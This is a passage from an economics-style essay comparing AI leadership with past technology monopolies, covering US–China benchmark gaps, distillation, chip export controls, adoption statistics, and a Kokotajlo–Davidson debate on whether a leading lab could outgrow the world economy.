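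The features that kept rivals out also limited what the commercial holders could do with their position. ASML can't expand without Zeiss, and neither firm can sell where its government forbids it. Holders can raise prices only so far, because customers can delay buying or pay for a rival's research, as Cornish mines did when they turned to pirate engines. Most of the value arose in the mines that Watt's engines drained, the textile mills that used German dyes and the companies that now design and use chips. To capture it, the holder would have had to take over its customers' industries, and a monopoly on one input didn't give it the skills or capital to do so.

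## Whether artificial intelligence fits the historical pattern

No AI developer controls its technology the way ASML controls EUV machines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another, while Chinese developers follow some months behind and let anyone download many of their models. France got mechanised cotton spinning about fourteen years after Britain, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. In AI the comparable lead is usually less than a year. But AI improves much faster than spinning machines did, so a lead of a few months may matter more than it would have in cotton spinning.

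### The leading American companies

The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI had the best model on 5 February 2026, Google on 19 February, and OpenAI again on 5 March. Anthropic's highest-scoring April model reached a level Google had passed eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April, was about two months behind. The margins of error are wider than these differences, so the order is uncertain.

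The lead kept passing from one company to another, and in November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Kokotajlo thought a project would need a lead of about 0.3 years, or nearly four months, even if progress were a hundred times faster than in the industrial era. Most gaps between the top American companies' released models are shorter than that.

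### How many months China is behind

New models arrive every few weeks or months, and a follower's model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader's. An estimate of the lead in time therefore depends on what the follower's model is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three options: the leading model that scores just above the follower's, the one that scores just below it, or a smooth line through all the leading models.

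The estimated lag depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind GPT-5, which it had passed, and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which it hadn't yet matched. Linear interpolation between the two gives a lag of about seven months.

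Epoch applied a more generous test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the parameters. For each day from January to May 2026, it found the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open model. The average gap was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score.

The same data can even support an estimate of an eight-month gap. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

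CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used a method from school examinations to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

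According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months, though DeepSeek conceded three to six months in its technical paper. The estimates differ in large part because developers could have seen some of the tests but not others. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so its larger estimate of the gap is harder to dismiss as an American agency's preference. Epoch also cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

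Two other estimates use different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each open model with the first closed model to score at least as high on Artificial Analysis's overall index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models' ability to break into computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for the same skill.

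| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
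| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on hacking tasks | 6–7 months |

GLM is a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The best open models were nearly all Chinese, so these estimates of the gap between open and closed models also roughly measure how far behind China was.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which is much less useful. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if the leader is still well ahead on harder work. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and China Daily's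 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

It is hard to tell whether China is catching up. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking and cost 40 percent less, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in its headline of a gap of up to nine months. Most of this evidence fits an American lead of roughly four to nine months, with no clear trend.

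### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety or competition, so the true gap is probably larger. For example, if American companies finished their models three months before release and Chinese companies one month before, a measured gap of seven months would mean a true gap of nine months.

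Released models are the right ones to compare when asking how soon other businesses get the technology, because a German factory can't use a model that stays inside a laboratory. Unreleased models matter more to the argument that one project could pull away, because a company can use them for its own research. The gap between American companies could also be wider than it looks, since outsiders don't know how capable each company's unreleased models are.

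### How the techniques get out

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of AI techniques spreading quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning but published the graph that Davidson thinks helped its competitors. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a similar model. R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch.

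DeepSeek gave a model many mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. With enough of this training, the model learned to write out long chains of reasoning and correct its own mistakes. DeepSeek then published both the method and the weights. It also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. Those smaller models became much better at reasoning without the expensive trial and error.

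Training one model on another's output is called distillation. A developer can do it without the original model's weights, as long as it can query the model, with or without permission. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, though its training data came from the web, which already contained a lot of AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

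AI knowledge also still spreads in older ways, through published papers, theft, and people who change jobs or countries. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about AI chips and data centres. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 percent. Fewer foreign researchers therefore learn American methods there and take them home, but China may also keep more of the people it trains.

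In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those that depend on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying or returning staff. If most of China's progress is of the second kind, a slowdown by American developers would slow China down as well. A follower that depends on copying might stay seven months behind for years and be unable to overtake. The size of the gap doesn't show how much China depends on copying, because a strong independent programme could also be seven months behind.

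The open release of AI models has no precedent in the history of cotton. A Bombay mill owner who bought a British spinning machine still had to find people who could run it well. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets much of the skill with it, because the weights contain what the model has learned. But the download doesn't include the chips to run the model, the knowledge needed to train the next one, or a business organised to use it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

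### Why last year's performance is cheap

In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today will cost about $22 in seven months, $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two years. Some costs fell much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

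Costs fall because chips improve, developers find more efficient designs, and small models learn from large ones. By the time a follower reaches the leader's old level, that level is therefore much cheaper. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

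A model can do serious work even if it only matches what the leading models could do earlier. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Such a capability becomes widely available once an open model reaches the necessary level, however far ahead the leaders are by then. An advantage that depends on always having the best model does not spread in the same way, because falling costs also let the leader run more copies of its own model.

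### Who has the chips

Computing power is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to build AI. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters in early 2025 and China about 15 percent. These shares are approximate because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the total, and companies have added a lot of capacity since. They also assign each cluster to the country where it is located, although Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

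No single country in the historical data held close to three quarters of world output. The United States would look much closer to Davidson's threshold of half the world economy if AI did most of the work and output depended on chips. But several competing companies own the American share of chips, and they rely on TSMC and ASML for new ones.

The American government began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, responded with the H800, which fell just within the limits. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek later used H800s to train the model on which it built R1.

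The government has since tightened the policy and then loosened it. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, but within months it allowed sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. New rules in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review and capped the quantity. Chinese officials at first held back purchases because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips.

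This resembles Britain's machinery laws in their last decades, when licences for some machines replaced a general ban. Smuggling is another similarity. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

The controls probably do limit Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Epoch's estimates suggest Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies facing these restrictions have concentrated on "good enough" open models.

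Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index. Moonshot almost matched a recent leader with fewer chips, perhaps because later developers can use better methods and other models' output. A shortage of chips may matter more afterwards, when a company wants to run millions of copies of a model or try thousands of research ideas at once. As with the British bans, nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so a stable gap of about seven months could mean either that the controls do little or that China would have caught up without them.

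### Who uses AI

Generative AI had users in almost every country within days of becoming available, according to WIPO. Adoption lags that once lasted decades have practically disappeared. Use per person remains very uneven, as it was for the telephone and the computer.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". In the first half of the year, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. The gap grew in percentage points, but the North's rate stayed at about 1.75 times the South's. The United States ranked 24th, at 28.3 percent, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 64 percent. The United States therefore has the leading developers but not the highest rate of use, a distinction that Ding would consider important.

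These figures count anyone who used AI at all. The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* found much larger differences in ChatGPT use. About 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used it in 2025, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure. Many people in the poorest countries have no internet access, so the gap across whole populations is wider.

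Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* reports a similar link between income and use of Claude. A country with 1 percent higher income per head had about 0.7 percent more use per head. If that relationship holds across a wide range of incomes, a country with ten times another's income per head would use Claude about five times as much per head. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or open models, so the relationship for AI in general could be weaker.

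So far AI fits the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found in older technologies, with shorter adoption lags but persistent gaps in how much people use the technology. Ding's theory, however, depends on how many industries reorganise their work around the technology, and the number of people who have opened a chatbot is a poor measure of that.

### If AI does the research

Kokotajlo thinks the pattern could end once AI does the research. In a 2025 discussion with Davidson, he argued that technology leaks because many people know how it works, and that in a laboratory run by AIs, the number of people with the important knowledge would fall towards zero. A rival government couldn't place a human spy among thousands of AI researchers in a data centre. He also expects a company to find it far easier to stop its AIs from leaking than to silence a whole industry. A leader whose AIs were well ahead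 would also be harder to hack.

The British record supports his premise, because most cotton technology left the country in the memories of workers such as Slater. But the leading AI companies still employ thousands of people, so nobody has tested the conclusion. The conclusion also assumes that a company can control its AIs reliably. A model is a set of files, so a single successful theft could give a rival the company's whole AI workforce rather than one worker's memories.

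Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline a great deal, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of the spread of technology. He thought selling products and publishing results mattered more, and that a company would still have commercial reasons to do both. R1 is some evidence for his view, since DeepSeek learned from a public announcement that the method worked. The accusations about distillation also support his view, because distillation depends on the leader selling access to its models. A company that kept its best model to itself would prevent distillation of that model but lose the revenue from selling access.

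They also disagreed about how much a six-month lead would matter. Davidson estimated that during a rapid burst of software improvement, it might equal a million-fold difference in effective computing power (the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software). He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. A lead of roughly the same length in early 2026 amounted to about the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

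Davidson's main reply was that such a burst might end with years of industrial growth still ahead, which would give followers time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial stages to overlap, so that by the time rivals had comparable AI, the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital. Davidson agreed that a leader who managed this within six months could outgrow everyone else.

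The table shows how fast capital would have to grow for that to happen, assuming that each country's share of physical capital equals its current share of world output at market exchange rates and that no other country builds anything in the meantime.

| Leader | Starting share | Growth needed to reach half | Doubling time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26% | 2.8-fold | 4 months |
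| China | 17% | 5-fold | 2.6 months |
| Israel | 0.5% | 200-fold | 24 days |

Kokotajlo included Israel because he thought even a small country could do it with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson wasn't sure that capital would double in under three months so soon after the burst of software progress. If it doubled once a year instead, as he expected just after artificial general intelligence, the United States would have only about a third of the total after six months. The disagreement is mostly about how fast machines can build machines, and neither cotton mills nor the present race between chatbots offers much evidence about that.

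Davidson expects production abroad to spread technology. It would also give other governments something to tax, even if an American company owned the factories. Kokotajlo answered that Europeans had built railways, mines and plantations in Africa, India and the Americas, often through peaceful trade, and the local people had not ended up in control. Davidson called the comparison chilling but remained less certain than Kokotajlo that the leader would outgrow everyone else.

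Competition between AI suppliers could decide how much foreign businesses learn. A single company that sold AI and also made the new products would have good reason to stop German customers from using its AI to copy those products. A company that sold only AI would gain from helping these customers, and so would a company with a close rival. Customers still have a wide choice at the end of 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese ones, and many of the Chinese models are free to download.
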